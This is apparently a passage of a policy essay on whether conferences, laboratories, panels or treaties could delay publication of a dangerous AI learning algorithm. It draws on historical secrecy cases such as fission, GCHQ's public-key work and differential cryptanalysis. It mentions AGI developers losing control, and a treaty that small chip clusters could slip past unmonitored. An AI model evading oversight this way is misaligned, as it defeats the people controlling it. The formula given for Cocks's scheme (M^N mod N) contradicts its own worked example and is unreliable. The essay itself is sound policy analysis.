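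### The ACL anonymity period

Starting in 2018, the language-processing conferences run by the ACL barred authors from posting a paper under their own names between one month before the submission deadline and the decision. The rule was meant to stop reviewers from learning who had written the papers. Authors who broke it risked rejection without review. The restriction lasted roughly three to five months, depending on the conference.

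The ACL's requirement did change when some people posted preprints. One language-processing researcher told Zhou and colleagues that his group used to wait until a paper was accepted, and began posting earlier after the ACL dropped the requirement. This is one person's account, and there is no good estimate of how many authors complied.

The rule also let anyone who finished early post a preprint before the month began. ICML had no such rule in 2021, but an ACL-style rule would have allowed more than half of its early preprints. Of the 1,934 submissions that were on arXiv before review ended, 1,016 had gone up more than a month before the deadline.

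Google's language model BERT became public through this opening and changed the field almost immediately. Google posted the paper in October 2018 and released the code within about three weeks. This complied with the rule, because the restricted period for the conference to which the paper was submitted didn't begin until November. By the time the conference took place in June 2019, researchers everywhere had been using the model for months. The ACL also came to accept anonymous preprints, which its review system could release on authors' behalf. These preprints still hid names, as the ACL intended, but allowing them would defeat a rule meant to hide a method.

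The ACL ended its anonymity period in early 2024, after a committee had reviewed the policy. Researchers had complained that waiting several months to post their papers was a heavy burden in a fast-moving field, especially for students who needed to show their work to employers. The policy also seemed to do little to reduce reviewer bias. *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (Elazar et al., 2023) analysed several years of ICLR submissions and found that posting early had only a small effect on a paper's chances, with no clear advantage for famous authors.

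### Who needs the venue most?

Both rules show that venues can move the date of a preprint by a few months when authors want what the venue offers. That would be a meaningful delay for this subject, but venues have the least power over authors who can do without acceptance. The transformer and BERT came from a company that could pay its researchers and publicise their papers regardless of what a conference decided. A preprint can also earn credit through citations without a venue. Su and colleagues found 22 submissions to ICML 2023 with more than 150 citations, and the conference had rejected seven of them.

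Venues have the most influence over someone like a student with an obscure theory of the cortex, because few people would read the preprint and the student would need publications to get a job. This is the kind of paper that worries Byrnes, who expects the decisive insight to look something like it at first, but reviewers would have the least reason to think it dangerous.

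## Has keeping results out of print ever delayed others?

Keeping results out of print has delayed others, in a few cases for many years. The H5N1 dispute kept two papers from ordinary readers for seven or eight months and from specialists hardly at all. Other results have stayed secret much longer, but in most of those cases a government or an employer kept the result to itself and no journal received a manuscript. Research on nuclear fission is the main exception, because physicists tried to control it through their journals.

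### Szilard's appeal to Joliot

In December 1938 scientists in Europe discovered fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits after a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists disliked secrecy in science. They also thought his chain reaction couldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind then.

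On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying fission. He warned that neutrons from fission might make extremely dangerous bombs possible, suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's case for secrecy with "Nuts!". Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission too, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in mid-March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

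Only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. It had just sent its papers to the Physical Review, the main American physics journal, then asked the journal to delay them. Fermi opposed the delay but went along with the majority. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

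Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, and its organisers expected Nature and the Royal Society's journal to cooperate. The editor of the Physical Review, who saw nearly every important American physics paper, also knew about it. But Joliot refused to take part, and on 22 April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Columbia gave up and released its papers.

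Joliot thought a bomb was many years away and secrecy was wrong in principle. If his team kept quiet and others didn't, it might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and he doubted that everyone would stick to it. A mistaken press report had also made it seem that Americans had already announced the main result.

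Szilard's scheme gained a few weeks at most. Only two groups were competing, and it failed because one of them refused to take part. Joliot's April paper also prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

### The committee that controlled the journals

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its government let physicists decide what to publish. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. In late May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting how a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, which was used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

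A few weeks later, the Physical Review printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had carried out the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen any connection with fission. The journal's editor knew the case for secrecy but did not recognize that it applied to this letter, even though people in the field already knew what to look for. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

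Meanwhile, the physicist Gregory Breit had secured a committee on uranium papers under the National Research Council, which advised the American government. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him any manuscript related to fission before publishing it. The committee circulated the papers by mail, cleared the harmless ones and restricted the others to a small number of scientists. Breit expected to publish the restricted papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Within weeks he completely controlled what American journals printed about fission, although no law gave him that authority.

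Breit's committee comes closest of the cases here to successful review by venues. It helped that physicists had no preprint server, that the German army was overrunning France, and that editors could recognise a uranium paper on sight.

The secret that may have mattered most was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which Columbia decided to withhold shortly before Breit's system existed. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon seemed the only practical choice. In spring 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the value, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request.

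German physicists later measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a value more than twice as high, probably because of impurities in their graphite. They gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough of it. Two of Joliot's former colleagues, who had fled to England, made a similar mistake, but unlike the Germans, they could eventually check their result against Fermi's. The Germans still hadn't built a working reactor when the war ended five years later.

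Withholding one measurement left Germany with the wrong value for years, but it would be wrong to attribute all five years to secrecy. Germany's programme had other problems, and a German laboratory with purer graphite could have found the right value in 1941. Weart claims only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

### Flerov notices the silence

The blackout also alerted a Soviet physicist to the research it was meant to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, then serving as an army officer, looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear research had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union do the same.

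The missing research was easy to notice. TIME had reported that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship", and that the Physical Review now appeared once a month instead of twice because so little new research could be printed. Flerov's letter may not have been decisive, since Soviet intelligence confirmed the Western programme separately before he returned from the front in 1943. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, according to the Nuclear Museum. Much of the intervening time must have gone into producing the bomb's materials, which the Soviet Union would have had to do even if the research had been published.

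The physicists hid measurements and methods, but not the idea of a bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, found it was common knowledge in 1939 that such a weapon had come closer. Anyone who noticed that fission papers were missing therefore already knew what their absence meant. A conference that refused one paper on learning would leave no visible gap among 20,000 submissions. But if several well-known researchers on the cortex suddenly stopped publishing, their colleagues would wonder why.

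### The NSA and the cryptographers

In the 1970s academics began to publish research on cryptography, the study of secret codes. Until then, governments had done most of the work in the field. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that open research would give other countries codes it couldn't break and expose weaknesses in codes already in use. Some of its equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, so a new discovery could make decades' worth of machines insecure.

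Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the first clash. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was about to hold a symposium with papers on powerful new codes. A member wrote to warn that presenting them might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director later denied that it had tried to suppress the research. The symposium went ahead, with some supervisors presenting for their students so that the speakers would have their universities' legal backing. The government took no action.

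Legal secrecy orders didn't last long either. In 1978 the US patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. After protests and wide press coverage, the government withdrew the order within about two months. It also lifted a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle hoped to sell.

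A study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer then rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted, and authors who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or follow the advice. Davida, who was in the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

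By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and considered two of them sensitive. The agency settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, though Wallerstein doesn't say whether the authors cut anything. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Authors didn't have to submit their papers to the agency, and by the time it read a manuscript, the journal's referees might have it too. MIT sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and to other specialists on the same day.

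Conditions for voluntary review in cryptography were about as good as one could hope for. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject better than almost anyone. The main track of NeurIPS now receives more than 200 times as many papers a year, and no agency has a comparable lead in judging which learning methods are dangerous.

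### Public-key encryption

While the NSA was negotiating over new papers, the British and American governments were already keeping two important ideas secret. These are the closest historical parallels to a secret learning algorithm, because each was short enough to explain on a page and needed no rare materials.

Codes traditionally required the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance, which was difficult for armies that needed huge numbers of keys. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable. Then he read a wartime report from the Bell telephone company, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line to drown out the speaker, then subtract it. The receiver needed no shared secret because he had made the noise himself.

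The scheme was impractical, but it showed Ellis that the thing was possible. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he wondered one night in bed whether the same could be done for ordinary written messages, and within minutes proved that in theory it could. He wrote this up in a secret report in January 1970. His experience is a good example of Bostrom's warning that knowing something is possible can help others repeat it.

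It took almost four more years to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, described one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), which is about a page long. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and announces only their product, N. The sender turns a message M, written as a number smaller than N, into

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With P = 3 and Q = 5, N is 15, and the message 7 becomes 13. The receiver uses P and Q to work out how to reverse this. Here the receiver cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2, then divides 13 itself by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves those remainders when divided by 5 and 3 is 7. An eavesdropper who knows N but not its factors is stuck if the primes are large enough, because factorising a huge number takes far too long.

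Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California who knew nothing of this work, publicly suggested the same idea in June 1976. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described a practical method, now called RSA, that is essentially Cocks's. GCHQ had kept the general idea from outsiders for nearly six and a half years and the practical method for about three years and four months. It didn't disclose its work until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts think GCHQ's claim is genuine.

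GCHQ took 46 months to get from the idea to a practical method, while outside researchers took ten. One pair of cases can't prove much, and Ellis blames his own weak number theory for part of the wait. But secrecy may also have slowed GCHQ, which could tell only its own staff, whereas a whole research community could read the outsiders' first paper. If secrecy slows the people who hold an idea as well as everyone else, Byrnes would welcome that, because he wants progress on the cortex to be slow everywhere.

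### Differential cryptanalysis

The second idea, a powerful way to attack codes later named differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret much longer. A team at IBM knew of it when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and they designed it to withstand the attack. DES became an American national standard in 1977. Coppersmith, who was on the team, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they kept the method unpublished after talks with the NSA.

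DES repeatedly mixes parts of the message with parts of a secret key, using an operation written ⊕ that compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. The attack depends on a simple fact about this operation:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here a and b are two messages and k is the key. The key cancels out, so an attacker who can get two messages encrypted can follow the difference between them without knowing the key. The difference changes as it passes through the rest of the cipher, but some changes are more likely than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can use those patterns to work out the key.

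Outsiders had the full specification of DES from the start, and some deduced several of its design rules from it, but they did not publish differential cryptanalysis until about 1990, a delay of about 16 years. A Dutch cryptographer used parts of the method in 1988, Sean Murphy published it in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed with several papers. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* gives the delay as 18 years in a late remark, because it counts up to when Coppersmith's team admitted that it had known, which was a little later.

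IBM had strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, so an attacker using that method needed to have more than 100 trillion chosen messages encrypted. People who designed other codes had not been warned about the method, and Murphy used it to break a code from the Japanese company NTT. IBM and the NSA also kept quiet about why DES was strong, which led many people to guess that they were hiding a weakness in it.

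### AI laboratories

AI companies keep methods secret mainly to stay ahead of competitors, and the delays they gain seem much shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning but didn't publish the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same general kind, and described how R1 was trained.

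OpenAI gained a delay of at least the four months between o1 and R1, since it must have had the method for some time before it launched o1. R1 may also have been less useful than o1, and we can't tell how closely the two methods match. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But anyone who followed DeepSeek's paper would have known how to train such a model.

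Google has restricted publication more tightly since it published the transformer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made it harder for staff to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists there. Papers that the company considers strategic now wait six months before publication, and one researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company had also held back results that made its own models look weak. Any publication filter carries this risk, because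 an organisation can use a rule meant to protect secrets to hide embarrassing results.

Outsiders cannot tell how long the embargo delays others. The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough indication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated three months.

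Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost half. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that such comparisons use simple standard set-ups, although developers train their models to work with more elaborate software.

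None of these figures directly measures how long a secret lasts. A competitor can match a model's scores without ever learning the original technique, by using a different one, more computing power, or training data generated by that model. A competitor may also understand the technique at once but spend four months getting the chips and training a model. This delay would almost vanish for a learning algorithm that needed only about ten chips.

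### What made some delays longer

The number of competitors seems to matter a great deal. If n groups are looking for an idea and each has a small, independent chance λ of finding it in any year, the average wait until somebody finds it is

1/(nλ) years.

Suppose 20 groups outside GCHQ could have thought of public-key encryption, and that six years was a typical wait for the first of them to do so. Each group alone would then have needed 120 years on average. With 1,000 equally capable groups, the average wait would be about six weeks. Real groups aren't independent, because they read the same papers and tend to overlook the same things, so adding more would shorten the wait by less than this. But machine learning has far more people looking for better methods than cryptography had in 1970.

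Others also have to know that there is something to look for. Ellis hadn't looked for a way to do without shared keys, because he thought it was obviously impossible, and the users of DES didn't know that a special attack had influenced its design. OpenAI, by contrast, sold access to a product that showed its method worked, and named the general technique. A company that wanted to earn money from an unusually efficient learning algorithm would likewise reveal that there was something to find. Even a vague announcement that a network learned from a hundredth of the usual data would lead thousands of people to look for the reason.

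Needing rare materials can make a delay much longer, as it did for the Soviet bomb, but it delays the use of an idea rather than its spread. The two cryptographic secrets needed no rare materials, so their long delays show that secrecy alone can sometimes hold back for years an idea that can be stated briefly. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to withhold a learning algorithm.

Legal force only partly explains why some results stayed secret. It probably helped GCHQ, whose staff had accepted secrecy as part of the job, but the American patent secrecy orders against outsiders failed within months. Breit's committee controlled what the journals published without any legal power. Most of the people who kept results secret for a long time agreed with the secrecy or worked for someone who did.

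Averages drawn from so few cases may mislead, because successful secrecy leaves few records. We know about Cocks's note because GCHQ chose to release it two decades after outsiders had published the same method. IBM's team disclosed its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis only after others had discovered it. A government has no reason to disclose an idea that nobody else has found, so the longest delays are missing from the list below. Many short delays are probably missing too, such as when a company holds back a paper for three months and another group publishes first.

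In the table, the delay runs until others had the result, whether or not the original holder had admitted to it by then.

| What was withheld | Who withheld it | Delay for others | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released by fission, 1939 | Physicists at Columbia | A few weeks at most | Joliot's team published its own results |
| How little carbon absorbs neutrons, 1940 | Physicists at Columbia | Up to five years for Germany, partly because of a German error | Germany lost the war |
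| American fission papers, from 1940 | Breit's committee and journal editors | Uncertain | Flerov noticed the silence by 1942, and Soviet intelligence confirmed the bomb project |
| Cryptography papers, to 1982 | The NSA, with authors' consent | None known | Two of about 46 papers raised concerns, which the NSA and the authors settled |
| The idea of public-key encryption, 1970 | GCHQ | Nearly six and a half years | Diffie and Hellman had the same idea |
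| Cocks's practical method, 1973 | GCHQ | About three years and four months | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it again |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM, after talks with the NSA | About 16 years | Murphy, Biham and Shamir published it |
| How OpenAI trained o1, 2024 | OpenAI | At least four months | DeepSeek published a method for a similar model |
| Strategic AI papers, from about 2025 | Google DeepMind | Six months by policy, actual effect unknown | The embargo on each paper expires |

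## What would give publication review more force, and at what cost?

A paper usually reaches a conference too late to be kept secret. Review would have more force if it took place inside the laboratory, if every venue followed the same rule, if a confidential panel handled the few most worrying papers, or if the law forbade publishing some results. Getting people to agree to a change is harder when it has to bind more of them.

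### Clearance inside the laboratory

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Its 2021 report, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, recommends that review start in the laboratory. The research lead would ask about possible harms when an idea first comes up, and return to the question as the work develops. Colleagues would discuss the answers, perhaps in a seminar. If they found a serious risk, the team would change direction or ask an ethics specialist for help. Work that could significantly advance the state of the art would get a closer look. Partnership on AI thinks venues would rarely need to withhold a paper if laboratories did this well.

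RAND's more formal procedure for its own biosecurity research adds little to a scientist's workload. Under the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, investigators usually need less than half an hour for the first form and about an hour for the second. Under this procedure, the imaginary cortex group would have to finish the final check before posting a preprint. Managers can convene a review body for a difficult case, but it only advises them.

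A laboratory can do this without anyone else's agreement, so its director could start this week. But laboratories that care little about the risk can skip it, and even those that care a lot still want credit for their discoveries. Partnership on AI notes that researchers also fear a rival will publish first while their own paper waits. Only the careful laboratories would face that disadvantage.

Scoring the risk would be difficult too. RAND's scale puts likelihoods as different as 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent in the same band. For a disaster that would kill 100 million people, expected deaths are 10,000 at the lower likelihood and a million at the higher one. RAND acknowledges this weakness and tells managers to think especially carefully about unlikely catastrophes. But a scientist with a new theory of the cortex might not be able to say which likelihood was closer to the truth.

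Funders could make clearance harder to skip. The American policy of July 2026 on high-risk biology relies on signed statements, audits and the threat of lost funding. A similar rule for learning algorithms would apply to university groups that depend on grants, but not to companies that pay for their own research.

### One rule for every venue

A refusal would matter more if authors couldn't take their paper elsewhere. Suppose the main conferences, arXiv and OpenReview (the website where NeurIPS and ICLR run their reviews) agreed on a common rule. Authors would answer the same question about hazards wherever they submitted. If the answer worried an editor or moderator, that venue would put the paper on hold and tell the others, which would also hold it until a shared committee decided.

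Conferences already cooperate a little on discipline. NeurIPS says in its 2026 handbook that it may give sister conferences the names of people who break its code of ethics. A shared hold on papers would go much further, and the organisers of every large conference and preprint server would have to accept it. Partnership on AI found it difficult to recommend even a common editorial policy, because AI has so many kinds of venue and its researchers don't agree on which work is risky. In stem-cell research, by contrast, journals could base their ethical rules on advice from an international society of specialists.

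The main weakness of a common rule across venues is that authors could still post papers on their own websites, so the rule would withhold formal credit more than the idea itself. That might be enough to make a student wait, since no venue would accept the paper, but it probably wouldn't make a company wait.

### NeurIPS and the sanctioned institutions

In March 2026 NeurIPS found out by accident how authors react when a leading conference refuses a whole class of papers. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that NeurIPS told authors, in a handbook released on 23 March, that American law left it "unable to accept or publish submissions" from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a US government search tool that covered many Chinese organisations, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

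Two Chinese professional bodies, for computing and automation, urged their members not to submit papers or do other academic work for the conference. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), joined the boycott on Friday 27 March. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review for NeurIPS, and that others suggested moving its foundation out of the United States. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the policy, as first worded, "pointless and self-destructive".

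NeurIPS backed down that same Friday. In a statement on its website, NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said the search tool covered far more restrictions than the conference was legally required to follow. It blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, replaced the link and welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals". Papers were not due until May, so it never had to refuse a paper under the broader rule.

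The apology didn't end the boycott. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST still would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS that year when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier NeurIPS reviews said that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared harming their careers. They made these plans before the deadline, so the plans don't show how many people stayed away.

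This is an imperfect test of a hazard rule, because NeurIPS was refusing papers based on where their authors worked. A hazard rule would depend on what a paper contained and might affect only a few authors a year. NeurIPS also kept a narrower sanctions rule, which it describes as consistent with its past practice and that of other international conferences. Authors seem to tolerate refusals that are narrow, familiar and required by law.

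A hazard rule would be new, and no law would require it. Chinese researchers presented more papers than Americans at NeurIPS in 2025, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. If the NeurIPS foundation, which is based in California, rejected a Chinese researcher's paper as too dangerous to publish, many would suspect it of protecting an American lead. NeurIPS would need Chinese scientists to help write the rule and judge cases, and it would be wise to recruit them before it rejects any paper under the rule.

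### A confidential panel for a few papers

A panel could examine a very small class of results in private. Partnership on AI recommends that venues assess potential harm separately from ordinary peer review, because it takes different skills from judging whether a paper is sound. The panel, a mixed group of specialists, would look at papers that reviewers wanted to accept but had flagged as a serious risk. It would first look for a way to publish them, such as cutting a section, releasing the work in stages or limiting access to the code.

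Partnership on AI warns that the panel should not rely only on the risks that authors describe, since authors would soon learn to hide the worst ones. It lists features that might justify closer scrutiny, including techniques that make some activity "vastly more scalable" and research that "represents a paradigm shift". A working version of the cortex group's rule would have both features. Yet the same report uses a new gradient descent technique as its example of work so far from any application that nobody could list all the consequences. Partnership on AI resolves this conflict, at least partly, by calling for a fuller discussion of consequences for a major breakthrough than for a small improvement.

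One conference could set up a panel without waiting for the others, if it could find members. Partnership on AI suggests a shared database of experts but points out that reviewers usually work unpaid. It also wants the field to consider an advisory body like the NSABB, with counterparts outside the United States, and would prefer not to wait for an AI incident comparable to the anthrax letters.

By the time a flagged paper reached the panel, though, several ordinary reviewers and chairs would have read it, and some might be working on the same problem. They would remember a good idea even if confidentiality rules barred them from using or sharing it. Suppose a dozen people read the paper, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing the idea on. The chance of a leak is then about 22 per cent. If only a panel of five reads it, the chance is just under 10 per cent.

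It would therefore be better if worried authors approached the panel directly, before submitting or posting anything. The panel could record the date of their discovery to protect their claim to be first, as Breit planned to do for the fission papers he withheld in 1940. This would work only if the authors noticed the danger themselves. Authors who thought their paper was an ordinary contribution to neuroscience would post it as usual.

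### A ban by treaty

An author can ignore any of these arrangements, and some people think governments should remove that choice. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, set out a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²².

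Limits on computing power would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. They conclude that the treaty must also restrict research.

Scher and colleagues propose that an international body sort restricted research into a controlled class, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited class, which they would stop. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The restrictions would cover new training methods that greatly reduce the computing needed for general-purpose AI. They would extend to brain-inspired AI and to connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, if either seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

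Each country would also run a secure system for people to report prohibited discoveries they had made by accident. That would help the cortex group, which now has nobody obvious to tell. To check that others were complying, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and could claim asylum.

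Nearly every government would have to join a halt or face pressure to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

The treaty would be weakest against the kind of discovery that worries Byrnes. It would allow up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and Byrnes's guess implies only about ten. The training run would be just large enough to need approval, but no inspector would be watching the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue alternative kinds of AI unnoticed. They put the technical staff of the leading companies at about 5,000 and think intelligence agencies could track a large share of the top researchers,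 but the agencies would probably not be tracking an obscure theorist of the cortex.

A ban could still slow researchers whom nobody was monitoring. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could start by restricting publication and funding. A theorist who couldn't publish, win a grant or recruit students would find it harder to turn an early idea into a working system.

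### What American law allows

The United States already treats one kind of knowledge this way. Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government used this "born secret" doctrine to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge temporarily blocked publication. Such an order is called prior restraint, and American courts very rarely allow it because the First Amendment protects free speech. The government dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court therefore never had a chance to decide whether the doctrine is constitutional.

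Congress would have to pass a new law to apply the doctrine to AI, and that law would be harder to defend. When the government argued that the bomb article was dangerous, it could point to a weapon it had built and tested. For a learning algorithm, it would have to ask a judge to stop a scientist from publishing because of a machine that nobody had built. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid inventors to disclose or even use an invention, but it applies to patent applications, so the cortex group could avoid it by not filing one.

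The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence, but American officials would struggle to do the same with a paper on learning. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the main US export rules, says in *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2025) that the rules don't apply to technology that comes out of fundamental research and that its authors intend to publish. The bureau adds in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that this is true whether or not a journal accepts the research. If a conference rejected a dangerous paper, its authors would therefore be as free to send it abroad as before.

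The exemption can also discourage researchers from withholding results. According to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, under the separate rules for military technology, university research no longer counts as fundamental if the researchers accept certain restrictions on publishing it. A group that signed a secrecy agreement with a confidential panel might therefore lose its exemption. If its method was on a list of controlled technology, the group could then need a licence to explain it to a foreign student in its own laboratory, because American law treats that as an export. A group that posted everything online would not face this risk. Any scheme that asks universities to withhold results should first settle with the government whether participants would keep the exemption.

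None of these rules requires a private conference to publish anything. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so NeurIPS may reject a paper because it looks dangerous. American officials have also backed away from interfering with journals. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers by authors in embargoed countries.

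### Whom would publication help?

A venue that can withhold a result still has to decide whether doing so would make people safer. Publishing helps both people who would use the result to do harm and people trying to prevent harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) suggest asking how much each group gains from publication beyond what it would have known anyway.

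Publication helps attackers most when they can apply an idea but could not have discovered it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists, how many more people would look for one after publication, and how easily the fix would spread.

These questions explain why computer-security researchers favour disclosure. A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Disclosure is even harder to justify for nuclear technology, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

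| Question | Software flaw | Learning algorithm that makes powerful AI cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Would others find it anyway? | Often, since flaws are common | Perhaps not for years |
| What else would they need? | Sometimes only ready-made code | Little for a finished method, a lot for an early theory |
| Is there a fix? | Usually | Nobody knows how to make such AI reliably safe |
| Would the fix spread? | Often automatically | Only if every developer adopted it |

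On Byrnes's assumptions, a finished method with working code would have a very wide Goldilocks zone. Even strong laboratories would gain from reading it, because few people could have discovered it themselves (Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case"). Fairly weak groups could use it too, because it would run on about ten chips. An early theory would have a narrower zone, mostly leading laboratories able to supply the missing parts. Publishing it would speed up the groups closest to building the system.

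Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, whereas Byrnes is at least as worried about well-meaning developers losing control of what they build. In an appendix on such accidents, Shevlane and Dafoe say the main defence is to fix the technology, and that researchers can delay publication until they have. For brain-like AGI, the fix would be a set of inborn drives that reliably made the system care about people. Safety researchers could look for those drives more effectively if they had the algorithm, but a panel could give it to a few dozen of them under managed access. Full publication would bring in many more people, most of whom would probably try to make the method work better rather than more safely.

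By this reasoning, withholding a finished method would be right as long as nobody had the repair and few others were close to the discovery. If several laboratories were a month away from it, a delay would achieve little and would keep safety researchers outside those laboratories uninformed. Shevlane and Dafoe would object to considering how close other laboratories are. They think authors should ignore the chance that somebody else will publish soon and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good principle for a conference writing a general rule, but the conference can't use it to estimate how much delay one refusal would gain, because that depends on what the rivals actually do.

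Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, for a significant fraction of AI research, publishing would do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth and better medicine, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

### Openness and restriction

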